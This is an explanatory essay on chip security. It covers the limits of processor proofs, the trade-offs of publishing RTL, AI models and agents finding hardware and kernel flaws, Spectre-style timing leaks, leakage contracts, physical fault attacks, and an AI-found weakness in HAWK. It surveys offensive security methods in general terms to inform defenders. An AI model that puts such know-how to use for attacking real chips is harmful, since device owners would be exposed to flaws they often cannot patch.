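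A system-on-chip combines processors with components such as memory, encryption units and network connections, so verification must also cover how the parts interact. In the 2026 survey, 97% of custom chip projects included at least one processor. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* argues that a product can fail even when each block is correct, the tests meet their coverage targets and the formal properties pass, because assumptions checked separately can conflict when the blocks are combined.

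The CHERIoT-Ibex proof assumes that any valid capability arriving from memory is well formed. Ploix and colleagues showed that the processor itself never creates a malformed one. But many chips also let other components write to memory directly, and they acknowledge that a faulty component could violate the assumption. These connections would be a good place for an AI model to start looking for flaws in a partly proved chip.

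### What a proof leaves out

A proof can only show that a design meets the specification someone wrote. If an engineer needs the counter never to exceed 5 but asks the model checker to prove that it never equals 7, the proof will succeed even though the counter reaches 6. Ploix and colleagues had to change the Sail specification before they could use it, partly because it required behaviour that the written RISC-V standard leaves optional. They are confident that their version complies with the standard, but acknowledge that their result applies only to that version. For one memory protection feature of plain Ibex, they used a proposed addition to the official Sail model that its maintainers had not yet accepted.

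The proof of CHERIoT-Ibex leaves out debug mode, errors on the connection to memory, and performance counters, mostly because these features have no formal specification. Multiplication and division do have one, but the team didn't try to complete those proofs because arithmetic circuits need different techniques.

A proof also covers only the configuration the engineers chose. Ibex has many options, and a manufacturer may switch on one that the proof excludes. The bug that another group found in CHERIoT-Ibex was in optional instructions, so this risk is real. Buyers would need to compare the proved configuration with their own chip's, which is easy only if the manufacturer publishes both.

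Assumptions about a chip's surroundings can fail too. Ploix and colleagues assumed that memory responds within 10 clock cycles, although the connection's rules allow any delay. This limit helped their processor proof in much the same way that letting the counter pause for at most 10 ticks makes a long enough k-step induction work again. Some of their lemmas don't depend on the limit, so slower memory is unlikely to cause trouble, but the stated result doesn't cover it. Physical interference is a more serious gap. The counter proof assumes that only the adder changes the counter's value. If an attacker disturbed the power supply and left a 5 in the counter, it would reach 7 at the next tick.

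The Ibex and Morello proofs do not cover timing either. A separate project, VeriCHERI, found that an attacker could in principle use timing to learn a little about any word in CHERIoT-Ibex's memory. The correctness proof could not have revealed this flaw.

The Ibex proofs also stop at the RTL, so they can't rule out mistakes or tampering in the later steps of making a chip.

Finally, people have to trust the tools. The Morello team translated Arm's specification with unverified software, and relied on an automatic solver for one lemma without having Isabelle check the solver's answer. The Ibex proof now runs on two independent sets of tools, so a bug in either model checker is much less likely to have produced a false result. But both runs use almost the same Sail-to-SystemVerilog compiler, which Ploix and colleagues tested but did not prove correct, and the team's own code for matching the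 processor's signals with the specification's inputs and outputs. A mistake in either could affect both runs, and the most direct way to find it is to read the code, which lowRISC has published.

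## Does publishing a chip's design help attackers or defenders more?

lowRISC publishes the Ibex source and its proof so that other people can find mistakes its own engineers missed. Attackers can read the same files, and they can now give them to an AI model that reads much faster than any person. A company designing a security chip therefore has to decide whether publishing the RTL will bring it more help or more trouble.

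The argument for secrecy is that an attacker with the chip's design code (RTL) can simulate the chip, watch every internal signal and search for flaws without a real device, while an attacker without it has only the manual and the finished chip. In *Cybersecurity in the Age of Instant Software*, the security writer Bruce Schneier expects automated attacks to target open-source software most, because vulnerabilities are easier to find in source code.

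Supporters of publication reply that secrecy mostly keeps out honest people. University researchers, customers and other companies can't review a closed design, while a well-funded attacker can experiment on the chip or steal the files. The company can use AI to search its own secret RTL for flaws, but its customers have to take its word that it did so and fixed what it found.

Much depends on how well AI models find flaws when they have the source, and how much worse they do without it.

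### Flaws that researchers planted

Early tests on chip code were small. In *SecureRAG-RTL*, Hasan, Airehenbuwa and colleagues (2026) gave models 14 flawed designs based on Hack@DAC 2021, a contest in which teams look for bugs that the organisers have hidden in a chip's source. The researchers added some of the flaws themselves. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each found 7 of the 14, and three smaller models specialised in programming found 4 each. The researchers then built a system that looks up likely weaknesses in a public catalogue and shows them to the model, and this system detected all 14. These counts don't show how often a model would wrongly flag a sound design.

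*SV-LLM* (Saha, Tarek and colleagues, 2025) splits the job of checking a chip's security among several cooperating models, which identify what the chip needs to protect, suggest possible threats, write test plans and build simulations to confirm suspected bugs. The researchers illustrated the system with case studies and experiments, but it predates the current models.

In *Lessons from the Hardware Hacking Competitions* (2026), Paria, Dasgupta and colleagues describe the methods that worked for them in three contests in 2024 and 2025, where the organisers had planted bugs in a copy of OpenTitan. Simulation exposed a bug that left debugging features switched on in finished products. Formal tools exposed a path by which software could read parts of an encryption key. GPT-4o helped to identify a disabled defence against side channels and two faults in a block that authenticates messages, both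 of which the formal tools had also caught. The team doesn't report how many of GPT-4o's suggestions were wrong. It advises treating each one as a candidate until a simulation or proof confirms it, partly because a model can write a valid property that checks the wrong thing.

The most informative test of current models on planted flaws is also the largest. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SecRTL-Bench*, took 270 designs from open projects, including OpenTitan and the CVA6 processor, and had AI agents plant 413 flaws in them. They confirmed each flaw by simulation, which had to show that the original design obeyed a security rule and the altered one broke it. The average case has 17 files and about 3,800 lines of code. The researchers then asked nine models to say whether a design had a flaw, name its type, point to the faulty lines and repair them. These are the results for six of the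 models when they could consult a catalogue of hardware weaknesses:

| Model | Flawed designs flagged | Accuracy in locating the lines (out of 100) | Flaws repaired | Overall score (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 74% | 51 | 71% | 60 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75% | 37 | 63% | 51 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 69% | 36 | 61% | 48 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 68% | 23 | 43% | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 84% | 10 | 28% | 22 |
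| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91% | 5 | 26% | 20 |

Claude Opus 5.5 flagged the most designs but was the worst of the six at locating the flaw. A model that called every design flawed would score 100% in the first column, so that column means little without a count of false alarms. Peng and colleagues also ran the models on the 270 original designs but don't report the false alarms separately. Their published detection rates seem to cover only the flawed designs, since GPT-6.1 Sol's rate without the catalogue, for example, is 67.07%, or 277 out of 413.

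The repair column is better evidence. A repair counted only if the chip still worked and the security violation was gone, which a model could hardly achieve without finding the flaw. By that standard, Gemini 4 Argon found about 7 in 10 flaws. When the researchers told the models each flaw's location and type, Gemini repaired 98% and GPT-6 Astra 97%. So the hard part is finding the flaw, which is also the part an attacker cares about.

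### Real flaws in open security chips

Tests with planted flaws can make models look better at finding flaws than they are. The original designs are public, so a model may notice an altered line because it remembers the original, without understanding why the change is dangerous. *Mjolnir* (MacDonald, Lundin and colleagues, 2026) mentions evidence of this in contest bugs and reports a search for real bugs instead.

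Their system, Mjolnir, is a team of AI agents that searches roots of trust for security flaws. One agent surveys the project, and others read one source file each. A reviewer agent rejects weak findings, and another agent tries to reproduce the rest using the project's test tools. All the agents receive a short description of what the chip must protect and from whom.

The researchers ran Mjolnir on six codebases from OpenTitan, Caliptra (an open root of trust for data centre chips) and OpenPRoT (firmware for roots of trust in servers). Maintainers confirmed 64 of its findings as previously unknown security bugs. The number of separate bugs is probably smaller, because 37 of the findings came from repeated scans of the same Caliptra firmware and the researchers did not remove duplicates. The other 27 came from single scans of the remaining five codebases.

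Five of those 27 were in the RTL of Earl Grey, an OpenTitan chip. They were the only flaws Mjolnir reported there. It reproduced all five in simulation, and the maintainers confirmed them. The scan covered 23,500 lines in 100 files and cost $146. OpenTitan's nightly tests had missed these bugs. Their severity isn't public because the researchers are withholding details until the maintainers have fixed the bugs. The researchers' definition of a security bug includes missing safeguards that matter only to an attacker with some further ability, such as physical access.

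False alarms were rare by that definition. On one part of Caliptra's firmware, all 24 of Mjolnir's findings with Gemini 3.8 Flash were genuine, compared with 67% to 79% of findings when the same model worked alone with a general prompt. But when two or more maintainers judged the same finding, they agreed only about half the time, mainly because one of them gave less weight to missing safeguards. The researchers settled the 26 disputes themselves, counting 20 as real bugs.

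Mjolnir also missed many bugs. In a test on 34 known bugs in Caliptra firmware, which maintainers fixed after the models' training ended, it found 17 with Gemini 4 Argon and 10 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. Five scans of the same firmware with Flash found 25 separate issues, 16 of which appeared in only one scan. Whoever can run more scans, attacker or defender, will find more.

Attackers can use the same tool, because its code is public. Maintainers have two advantages over them. First, they know what the chip is supposed to guarantee. When Mjolnir was not given a description of what to protect, the share of its findings that were genuine fell from 100% to 76%. Peng and colleagues found that telling models a design's security requirements helped them locate flaws, while also naming the exact type of weakness hardly helped. This advantage is limited, because open projects tend to publish their requirements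 too.

Maintainers can also catch bugs before they reach a chip, when attackers reading the same code have nothing to attack yet. Three root-of-trust projects already run Mjolnir on proposed code changes and have scanned more than 800 in four months.

A company could scan a secret design in the same way. Mjolnir is also not a case of outsiders finding bugs because the code was public, since four of its five authors did the work while at Google, one of the main companies behind OpenTitan. Publishing the designs did let them test their method on several projects and show the results to outsiders.

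### What automated processor testing finds

Engineers were automating the search for bugs long before language models. One method, fuzzing, tests a system on large numbers of generated inputs and checks for wrong behaviour, usually using earlier results to choose new inputs. Fuzzing has uncovered thousands of vulnerabilities in open-source software but is much less established for chips. Abarajithan, Ma and colleagues (2026) surveyed 52 hardware fuzzers in *SoK* and describe industrial adoption of hardware fuzzing as still at an early stage.

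One reason is that faulty software often crashes, whereas a faulty chip design usually keeps running in simulation and gives a wrong answer, so the fuzzer needs a way to detect the mistake. Most fuzzers for processor RTL check results against a reference model, as ordinary simulation does. A second survey, *SoK* (Murali, Saravanan and colleagues, 2026), shows that this mainly exposes functional errors and departures from the ISA.

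Fuzzing misses flaws that leave the visible results correct, such as secrets leaking through timing, unless someone adds a special check. Murali and colleagues list about 20 fuzzers that work on RTL, only two of which have found timing leaks. Abarajithan and colleagues add that a fuzzer can't find a flaw if it never generates the input that triggers it or runs out of time first.

Publishing a chip's RTL lets a fuzzer monitor internal signals and steer towards parts of the design it hasn't yet exercised. On a closed chip, the fuzzer has access to little more than results and a few performance counters, but running tests on a real chip is much faster than simulating the RTL. The tool Thomas and colleagues used to find GhostWrite ran up to 59,205 instructions a second on one processor core. Cascade, a leading RTL fuzzer, ran 26 a second when simulating the published C910 source.

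Thomas and colleagues' tool tests chips without access to their designs, but its speed made up for most of that disadvantage. They took 23 bugs that Cascade had found in open cores and that an ordinary program could trigger. Their tool could generate a test for 22 of them, and they estimate that it would find all 22 in under ten seconds on manufactured versions of those cores. A closed design therefore offers little protection against this kind of bug once the chip is on sale.

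### Why openness did not catch GhostWrite

GhostWrite is a severe flaw in a processor whose core T-Head had published. Thomas and colleagues ran the fuzzer Cascade on the published C906 and C910 source code for 14 days, using 64 processor cores. It found only status-register discrepancies with no security consequences.

It could not have found GhostWrite, because the flaw is in the vector unit, which processes many numbers at once and is missing from the published source. According to a discussion on the project's website, the vector standard wasn't final when T-Head released the code. The chips on sale had a vector unit anyway.

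Publishing the missing part might not have been enough to expose GhostWrite. Cascade doesn't generate vector instructions or invalid instruction codes like the one that triggers GhostWrite. It also doesn't set up virtual memory, the system that keeps programs out of each other's memory, so it couldn't have noticed an instruction that bypasses that protection. Cascade also missed the C906's freezing flaw, which was in the published source. An AI model reading the code might have done better, though nobody seems to have published such a test.

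The flaws were harder to fix than to find. The team told T-Head about GhostWrite in February 2024, and in April it told Scaleway, a cloud company that had begun renting out C910 machines. T-Head had issued no update when CISPA, the German research centre where the team works, described the case. Owners can block GhostWrite by switching off the vector unit, which Linux has done since version 6.14, but according to CISPA this also makes core functions of the processor unusable. CISPA knew of no workable fix for the C906. Intel and AMD can correct some flaws in processors they have already sold by updating microcode, a layer of instructions inside the chip. Thomas and colleagues point out that RISC-V processors are too simple to be repaired this way.

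### Searching without the source

If secrecy protected software well, AI models would struggle to find flaws in programs whose source code they had never seen. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, tested seven models on 12 components of the Windows 11 kernel. Microsoft distributes these components only as binaries, the machine code that a processor runs. Each model had a binary, a debugger, test machines without internet access and a disassembler, which turns machine code into instructions people can read, but no hint about where to look. A report counted only if it included a program that crashed the kernel when an automated judge ran it on fresh machines.

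The models found bugs in all 12 components. Across all experiments, the researchers counted 146 separate bugs that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months after the one the models had studied. In the main comparison, GPT-6 Sol found 116 bugs at about $37 each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, an open-weight model, found only 19, but at $11 each.

The judge rejected 58 of the 334 reports in that comparison, mostly because the crash never happened or the test program wouldn't build. Of the 248 that remained after removing each model's duplicates, the judge thought 64 might let an attacker run code or gain extra privileges. The rest could leak data or merely crash the machine. Three components that read disk images accounted for three quarters of the total.

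The researchers then made the binaries harder to read, and GPT-6 Sol found considerably fewer bugs but still found some. Without symbols, the names of functions and data that Microsoft supplies to help people debug Windows, it found 44 bugs instead of an average of 70, a drop of 37%. Without the disassembler it found 23, a drop of 67%. Each figure comes from a single set of 12 runs, and the true drop from removing symbols could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 54%.

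Kim and colleagues never gave the models the source code, so their study can't show how many more bugs the models would have found with it. It does largely settle how well AI tools work on closed commercial software, which Schneier had called the first unknown.

The result applies only partly to chips. Everyone who runs Windows has a complete copy of the program in a form that a disassembler can read. A chip's owner also has all of its circuits, but recovering the RTL from silicon takes a laboratory and a great deal of work. Secrecy therefore probably protects RTL better than it protects software, though nobody seems to have measured by how much. It protects the chip's firmware less well if an attacker can copy it.

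Keeping a processor's design secret also doesn't stop buyers from running instructions on it to look for flaws. Thomas and colleagues tested two fully closed processors and found flaws in T-Head's C908 in under 15 minutes and in SpacemiT's X60 in under 50. Those flaws appear when a program runs a particular instruction, but a mistake in how a security chip handles its keys might stay hidden much longer.

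### Have models seen too little chip code?

Some people in the industry think chips are safer than software for now because AI models have had little chip code to learn from. The best-known source for this view is Arteris' *AI-Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*. Arteris sells tools for checking chip security, and the head of that business makes the same argument more briefly in *AI-Accelerated Software Security Vulnerability Discovery* (Kuehlmann, 2026).

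Arteris counts fewer than 900 designs in the archive of OpenCores, an open hardware project, and a few dozen production-quality open RISC-V designs. By comparison, the main JavaScript collection alone has 3.1 million packages. Arteris puts the overall gap at roughly ten-thousandfold and cites it as one reason the leading models had reported no notable hardware vulnerabilities by spring 2026.

Arteris has less commercial interest in that reassurance than in the warning that follows it. The company expects AI to start finding chip flaws soon and advises companies to spend more on checking security before manufacture, which is what its tools are for. Its figures show recorded hardware vulnerabilities rising from 115 in 2020 to 566 in 2025. This rise supports the warning less than it seems to, because more people have been looking for such flaws since Spectre and Meltdown.

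Researchers without products to sell have also blamed the shortage of chip code. Hasan and colleagues used it to explain why GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro found only half of the flaws in their study. That explanation was reasonable for those models, but it is a poor reason to feel safe now. Mjolnir found the Earl Grey bugs with Gemini 3.8 Flash, a general-purpose model that the researchers chose partly for its low price. When Peng and colleagues gave nine models a catalogue of hardware weaknesses, all of them got better at naming the type of flaw, but only four improved at both locating and repairing it. Ignorance of hardware security is evidently not the models' main limitation.

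If the shortage still protects chips, every published design weakens that protection a little. Arteris suggests that models could learn common patterns from OpenTitan and Caliptra and then look for similar mistakes in closed chips. What others publish would therefore affect even a company that keeps its own RTL secret.

### When the flaw is in silicon

Software makers can often send out a fix for a flaw within days. Chip makers can sometimes work around a flaw by changing firmware or microcode, though this often slows the chip or disables a feature. Other flaws last until the owner replaces the chip. MacDonald and colleagues note that these include mistakes in the RTL and in the boot ROM, the permanent code that a chip runs first. If the Earl Grey flaws are also in chips already on sale, no update will remove them from the circuits.

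AI makes publishing a chip's design riskier because models keep improving after the chip is made. Suppose a design has 20 flaws and its reviewers use a model that finds 10 of them before manufacture. The other 10 go into every chip. Two years later, anyone with the published RTL could use a better model to find 5 of those, and the owners couldn't repair them. If the company had kept the design secret and run the first model itself, the chips would have the same 10 flaws, but attackers would have to find them without the RTL.

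In this example, publishing the design helps defenders more than attackers only if outsiders find flaws that the company would have missed, and find them early enough to matter. That is plausible for a project like OpenTitan, which develops its design in public and has maintainers who act on reports. It is much less likely when a company publishes all or part of a design after the chips have gone on sale, with nobody responsible for reviewing it. Outsiders can still warn owners and improve the next version, but attackers can immediately use any flaws they find.

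Secrecy delays attackers by an unknown amount, and its value depends on the company searching its own design for flaws as hard as outsiders would have. Customers can't check whether it did. That is a lot to take on trust for a chip that protects many other systems and stays in use for a decade, so publishing the design during development seems better, provided that somebody pays for repeated searches before manufacture. Designers can also put more of the security logic in firmware, which owners can update, although an attacker who replaces the firmware then gains more.

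## Which attacks get past a correctly designed processor?

Suppose a company publishes its RTL early, pays for repeated searches for bugs and ends up with a processor that always obeys its ISA. An attacker might still extract secrets from it, because the ISA doesn't specify how long an instruction takes or how much power it uses. ISA designers leave these open deliberately so that chip makers can build faster processors that run the same programs.

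### Correct answers that take different times

*Foundations of Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts* (Reineke, 2026) describes a toy processor that always gives correct answers. It takes 32 clock cycles to divide one number by another, unless the divisor is 0 or 1, in which case it uses a shortcut and takes one cycle.

Suppose that a program on this processor does one division for each bit of a secret 128-bit key, dividing by 1 when the bit is 0 and by 3 when it is 1. Each 0 then takes 1 cycle and each 1 takes 32. If the divisions take 2,112 cycles in total, the key must have 64 zeros and 64 ones, since 64 × 1 + 64 × 32 = 2,112. This doesn't help an attacker much, because about 2<sup>124</sup> keys fit that description. But an attacker who can time each division separately can read off the whole key. If the processor took 32 cycles for every division, all keys would take 4,096 cycles and the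 attacker would learn nothing from the timing. Both versions of the processor conform to the same ISA.

Better hardware can't fix every leak of this kind. If a program waits one second for one value of a secret and 100 seconds for another, no processor can hide the difference. People who write encryption software therefore follow "constant-time" rules. A secret must not affect which instructions the program runs, which memory addresses it uses, or the inputs to any instruction whose duration depends on them. Programmers can't be sure which instructions vary in duration, because manufacturers don't publish enough detail about their processors.

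The rule about addresses exists because of caches, which are small, fast memories that hold recently used data. Reading from a cache takes a few cycles, while reading from main memory can take hundreds. Programs that share a cache affect how quickly each other's data arrives, so one may be able to work out which addresses another has used.

### When the processor predicts wrongly

Fast processors predict the outcome of some decisions in a program and carry on before the outcome is known, which engineers call speculative execution. Suppose a program checks that a requested item is on a 100-item list before reading it. The processor predicts that the check will pass and starts reading straight away. If the check fails, the processor discards what it read. But the discarded instructions may have changed the cache in a way that depends on the data, and another program may detect the change by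 timing its own reads. The processor complies with the ISA throughout, because the ISA covers only the results that the processor keeps.

Spectre, which researchers disclosed in 2018, works this way, and new variants still appear. In September 2026 the research group VUSec disclosed one named Branch Target Reuse. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, reports that it targets just-in-time compilers, which translate programs into machine code while they run. Attackers who use speculative leaks usually need to run code on the victim's processor, but this is often easy because they can rent a share of a cloud server or put the code on a website for visitors' browsers to run.

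Chip makers can be wrong about their own products. In November 2026 Google Cloud warned customers about three speculative-execution leaks in Turin, AMD's current generation of server processors. Two of them had been public since July 2025 for older AMD processors, and AMD had said that the design behind Turin was not vulnerable to them. AMD has now corrected that statement, according to The Hacker News' *Google Cloud Warns Three AMD Turin CPU Flaws Could Leak Data* (2026). Google rates the problem as medium severity, and neither company has reported any attacks. But customers could not check AMD's original statement against the design, which is closed.

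Publishing the design hasn't prevented such leaks either. Researchers from CISPA and KU Leuven showed that two commercial RISC-V processors, SiFive's P550 and T-Head's partly published C910, are vulnerable to all the major Spectre variants. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that the researchers read arbitrary Linux kernel memory on the C910 at 338 bytes a second. At that rate, an attacker who knows where a 32-byte key is stored can read it in a tenth of a second, though a megabyte takes about 49 minutes. Linux has accepted some patches, but defences written for Intel and Arm chips don't carry over directly.

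In 2018 the RISC-V Foundation said that no RISC-V chip announced by then was susceptible to Spectre or Meltdown. RISC-V processors have since become faster by using the same kinds of prediction as their competitors.

### Writing down what a chip may reveal

The ISA doesn't guarantee that a program's secrets stay hidden from an attacker. Researchers have proposed adding a guarantee, called a leakage contract, which lists what each instruction may reveal. For the toy processor, a contract might state that every division reveals its divisor. A programmer could then tell, without knowing anything about the processor's circuits, that a program that always divides by 7 is safe and that the program that divides by 1 or 3 depending on a key bit is not.

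A processor satisfies a contract if any two runs that look the same under the contract also look the same to the attacker. The runs must start with the same cache contents and other hidden state, because differences there could affect timing for unrelated reasons. The toy processor would violate a contract stating that a division reveals only the number being divided, because dividing 0 by 0 takes 1 cycle and dividing 0 by 42 takes 32, yet the two runs look the same under that contract. A contract stating that each division reveals whether its divisor is 0 or 1 would be correct. It would also be more precise than one that reveals the whole divisor, so it would allow more programs.

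Functional proofs help here. Reineke explains that once someone has proved that a processor obeys its ISA, the leakage check can look at the processor's behaviour alone, without comparing it with the ISA again. Researchers have checked several open cores in different ways:

| Open core | Size | What researchers have done |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRISCV | Small, runs instructions in order | Proved that it satisfies a contract |
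| Sodor-2 | Teaching core with two pipeline stages | Proved that it satisfies a contract |
| Ibex | Two stages in the "small" configuration | Proved that it satisfies a contract, and separately proved a contract about power use |
| Rocket | Five stages, in order | Fuzzed it against contracts |
| CVA6 | Six stages, can run Linux | Derived a contract from tests, which can miss leaks |
| BOOM | Ten stages, out of order | Fuzzed it against contracts, and identified instructions that are safe to use on secret data |

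The proofs in the first three rows include those in *Synthesis of Sound and Precise Leakage Contracts for Open-Source RISC-V Processors* (2025), which describes a tool that both writes the contract and proves it. People still have to suggest which kinds of leak it should consider. The functional proof of Ibex described earlier covers a three-stage version, so the two results don't apply to the same processor. A manufacturer would need both proofs for the configuration it sells.

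As with functional proofs, current methods don't scale to complex commercial processors, and some need people to annotate the design by hand. BOOM, the exception in the table, has a weaker guarantee. The method used on it sorts instructions into safe and unsafe. Every useful program needs branches and memory accesses, but the method counts them all as unsafe, even those that involve only public data. *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts* (2025) describes a tool that searches simulations of Rocket and BOOM for violations.

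Contracts have been more productive as a way to find leaks. Researchers ran pairs of tests that a contract treats as identical and looked for differences, which requires no access to the design. They found several previously unknown speculative leaks in Intel and AMD processors and one in Arm's Cortex-A53. *Automated Template-free Synthesis of Instruction-Centric Leakage Contracts for Black-Box CPUs* (Moreno Sánchez, Patrignani and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that writes a contract for a closed chip from measurements alone. On one x86 and one Arm processor, the tool's contracts described well-known leaks, such as those through the data cache. The contracts cover every leak that appeared during testing, but the tool can't rule out others.

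Manufacturers already offer something similar for a few instructions. Arm and Intel let a program switch on a mode in which certain instructions take the same time whatever data they process, and RISC-V has an equivalent that is always on. These guarantees don't cover timing differences caused by speculation, so they fall short of a full contract.

### Speculation on CHERI processors

CHERI's rules are part of the ISA, so they govern the results a program keeps, but a CHERI processor might briefly break them while it speculates. Fuchs and colleagues showed that this happened on CHERI-Toooba, an experimental CHERI processor, and that attackers could use it to get around CHERI's memory protection. They proposed a rule to prevent it, the Capability Speculation Contract, which requires even a speculative access to be authorised by a capability that the program already holds or could reach through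 the ones it holds.

That rule keeps an untrusted program inside its compartment. It doesn't protect a secret that a program is allowed to use, such as an encryption library's key, because the library holds a valid capability for it. *SCHERI* (Song, Bognar and colleagues, 2026) shows that a program can follow the constant-time rules, run on a processor that respects the Capability Speculation Contract, and still leak its key through speculation.

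BLACKOUT, another extension of CHERI, is designed to close this gap by marking secret data and stopping it from affecting the processor's timing. Song and colleagues identified five ways in which secret data could lose its mark, mostly involving the stack, and demonstrated two of them on the BLACKOUT prototype. Their design, SCHERI, instead treats everything on the stack as secret unless the processor has marked it as public, so a missing mark slows the program down rather than exposing a secret.

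A mathematical proof shows that on SCHERI, a program that is constant-time without speculation stays constant-time with it. The proof applies to a simplified model that leaves out some CHERI features, such as sealed capabilities, and a chip maker would still have to show that its RTL matches the model. BLACKOUT's designers had also argued that their processor was secure, by listing rules it must maintain, but they relaxed some of those rules to make the stack work efficiently. The leaks were in those exceptions, and a formal proof should expose that sort of mistake.

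The problem mainly concerns CHERI processors for phones, laptops and servers. CHERIoT-Ibex has no branch predictor, so it gives attackers much less to exploit, although the VeriCHERI project found a small timing leak in it. CHERI also doesn't stop a program's own code from breaking the constant-time rules, for example by choosing memory addresses according to a secret, as long as every access stays within bounds.

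### What AI agents have found so far

Side-channel research used to need specialists who could spend weeks measuring one processor. In work published in 2026, AI agents took over some of this labour, though people still did much of the thinking.

In *uGen*, Dipta, Tiemann and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write programs that test a machine for known leaks through caches and speculation. Experts normally have to rewrite such programs for each type of processor. In one comparison on an Arm server processor, a single agent with measuring tools failed in all ten runs, and often attributed this to the machine's defences or background noise. Given documents of expert knowledge, it succeeded in five of ten. Using one agent to write the program and another to check it raised this to seven. The documents came from comparing failed attempts with working programs that people had annotated, so the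 agents were rebuilding known attacks with a lot of guidance. Once the documents existed, the agents could produce a working test for $1.25 in under four minutes.

Lyu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) gave agents less help in *ProcReverser*. People wrote 26 questions about a processor's prediction and caching, which determine which Spectre attacks and defences work on it. The agents designed and ran their own experiments to answer them, but the study produced no new attack. On the C910, the researchers could check the answers to 16 questions. Of the agents' attempts at these, 81% were correct, and they got 15 of the 16 right at least once in five tries. They failed every time to work out how many instructions the processor runs before it discovers a wrong prediction. On the P550, they reached conclusions on 23 of the 26 questions, but the researchers had no reference answers to check them against.

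The agents sometimes drew firm conclusions from weak evidence. In one case they kept repeating a measurement that couldn't distinguish between two explanations, then chose the wrong explanation. Adding a program that compared the raw data with predictions the agents had registered beforehand raised the success rate on the C910 from 69% to 81%.

In *Rethinking Side-Channel Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used AI to search the iPhone's operating system for information it reveals to ordinary apps, and found 39 previously unreported sources across 24 system interfaces. An app with no special permissions could identify which of 100 other apps was in use with 98% accuracy, or 95% without the sources that earlier studies had reported. People had started the search with those known sources, and a separate checking step discarded ideas that didn't work on a real phone. The researchers told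 Apple in January 2026. A better processor would make little difference, because the operating system itself gives apps this information. Apple can fix such leaks by changing its software.

These studies probably understate what attackers could now do. Dipta and colleagues used models from 2024 and 2025, and Lyu and colleagues used GLM-5.3-Flash from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. GPT-6 Astra formed hypotheses and ran its own experiments on AISI's simulated network, and side-channel research needs much the same skills. Designers of an obscure chip with undocumented timing should not rely on the tedium of measuring it for protection.

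AI may help with physical measurements too. The survey *LLM agents security duality* (2026) describes AgentSCA as the first use of a language model agent to analyse physical side channels. The agent reads a hardware description, writes measurement scripts and refines them using statistical feedback. A person still has to connect the equipment to the device.

### Attackers who can touch the machine

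A person holding a device can measure its power use or radio emissions while it handles a key. They can also cause faults, for example by disturbing the power supply or aiming a laser at the chip. CHERI's designers explicitly exclude physical attacks from what it protects against. Schreyer's master's thesis, *CHERI under Fault Injection*, examined how much protection would remain under such faults, in an emulator that could flip chosen bits or skip chosen checks. One or two precisely placed faults made buffer overflows, use-after-free attacks and control-flow hijacking possible again.

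Placing a fault in an emulator is much easier than hitting one bit on a real chip, so these counts are the minimum an attacker would need. CHERI also made attacks harder than on an ordinary processor, where the same bugs can be exploited without a fault. Schreyer suggests defences such as error-correcting codes for stored capabilities and doing critical checks twice. These would also help against Rowhammer, which lets software flip bits by rapidly accessing nearby memory, without physical access to the machine.

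OpenTitan's designers planned for attackers with physical access to the chip. *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer AISEC, describes tests of engineering samples and the production chips used in Chromebooks. The institute used side-channel measurements, laser and electromagnetic fault injection, and photon emission analysis, which locates active circuits by the faint light they give off. It examined the Ibex core, the memory and the encryption units, and assumed very capable attackers. lowRISC supplied special firmware for the tests.

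Fraunhofer AISEC says the work "led to several hardening measures", which it expects to benefit future versions of the chip. But it hasn't disclosed which attacks succeeded, how long they took, or whether the chips already on sale lack any of the improvements. Outsiders therefore know that a serious laboratory tested OpenTitan but not how well the chip did. They can find out more for themselves than they could with a closed chip, because OpenTitan publishes its design and its catalogue of side-channel and fault-injection tests, though few people have the lasers to run all the tests.

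Cloud servers raise a different problem, since the people with physical access are the provider's own staff. Providers offer confidential computing, in which the processor encrypts a customer's memory so that, in principle, even the provider can't read it. In 2025 academic teams published three attacks on this protection, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, all of which used a device attached to the connection between the processor and its memory. The Battering RAM device cost about $50. TEE.fail worked on DDR5, the newest type of server memory, with equipment that cost less than $1,000.

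These attacks work because the processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same result, so someone watching the connection can recognise repeated values. Intel and AMD treat such attacks as outside what their products are meant to withstand. An open design would make the weakness easier to see, but fixing it requires changing the memory encryption in a way that uses more memory or time. Unmitigated Risk concludes that customers should keep long-lived keys on hardware they own, such as a security key or the secure chip in a laptop. It cites a rule Microsoft published in 2000 that if an attacker has unrestricted physical access to your computer, it isn't your computer anymore.

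AI helps remote attackers far more than physical ones. A criminal can run a thousand copies of a model against a thousand servers, but a physical attack requires someone to handle each device. If a laboratory needs two days to extract a key from one device, 1,000 devices take it 2,000 days. The exception is a key that works beyond the device it came from. If all 1,000 devices share a key, the attacker needs one device and two days, and can do the rest over the internet.

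TEE.fail and WireTap both recovered attestation keys, which servers use to prove to remote customers that they are genuine and have their protections switched on. Someone who has such a key can make an unprotected machine pass as a protected one. To keep physical attacks from spreading, designers should give each device its own keys and make sure others can revoke them.

### A correct chip running a weak algorithm

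None of these protections helps if the mathematics behind a chip's encryption or signatures fails. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard for digital signatures that quantum computers couldn't forge, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic reported in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. The work took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000. Nobody had deployed HAWK, and its designers withdrew it the next day.

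Halving a key's strength in bits cuts the work of breaking it by far more than half. If breaking a key should take 2<sup>128</sup> steps, halving its strength leaves 2<sup>64</sup>, about 18 billion billion times fewer. A team could have proved that its chip computed HAWK signatures exactly as specified, in constant time and with full resistance to laser attacks, and an attacker would still have needed only the smaller number of steps.

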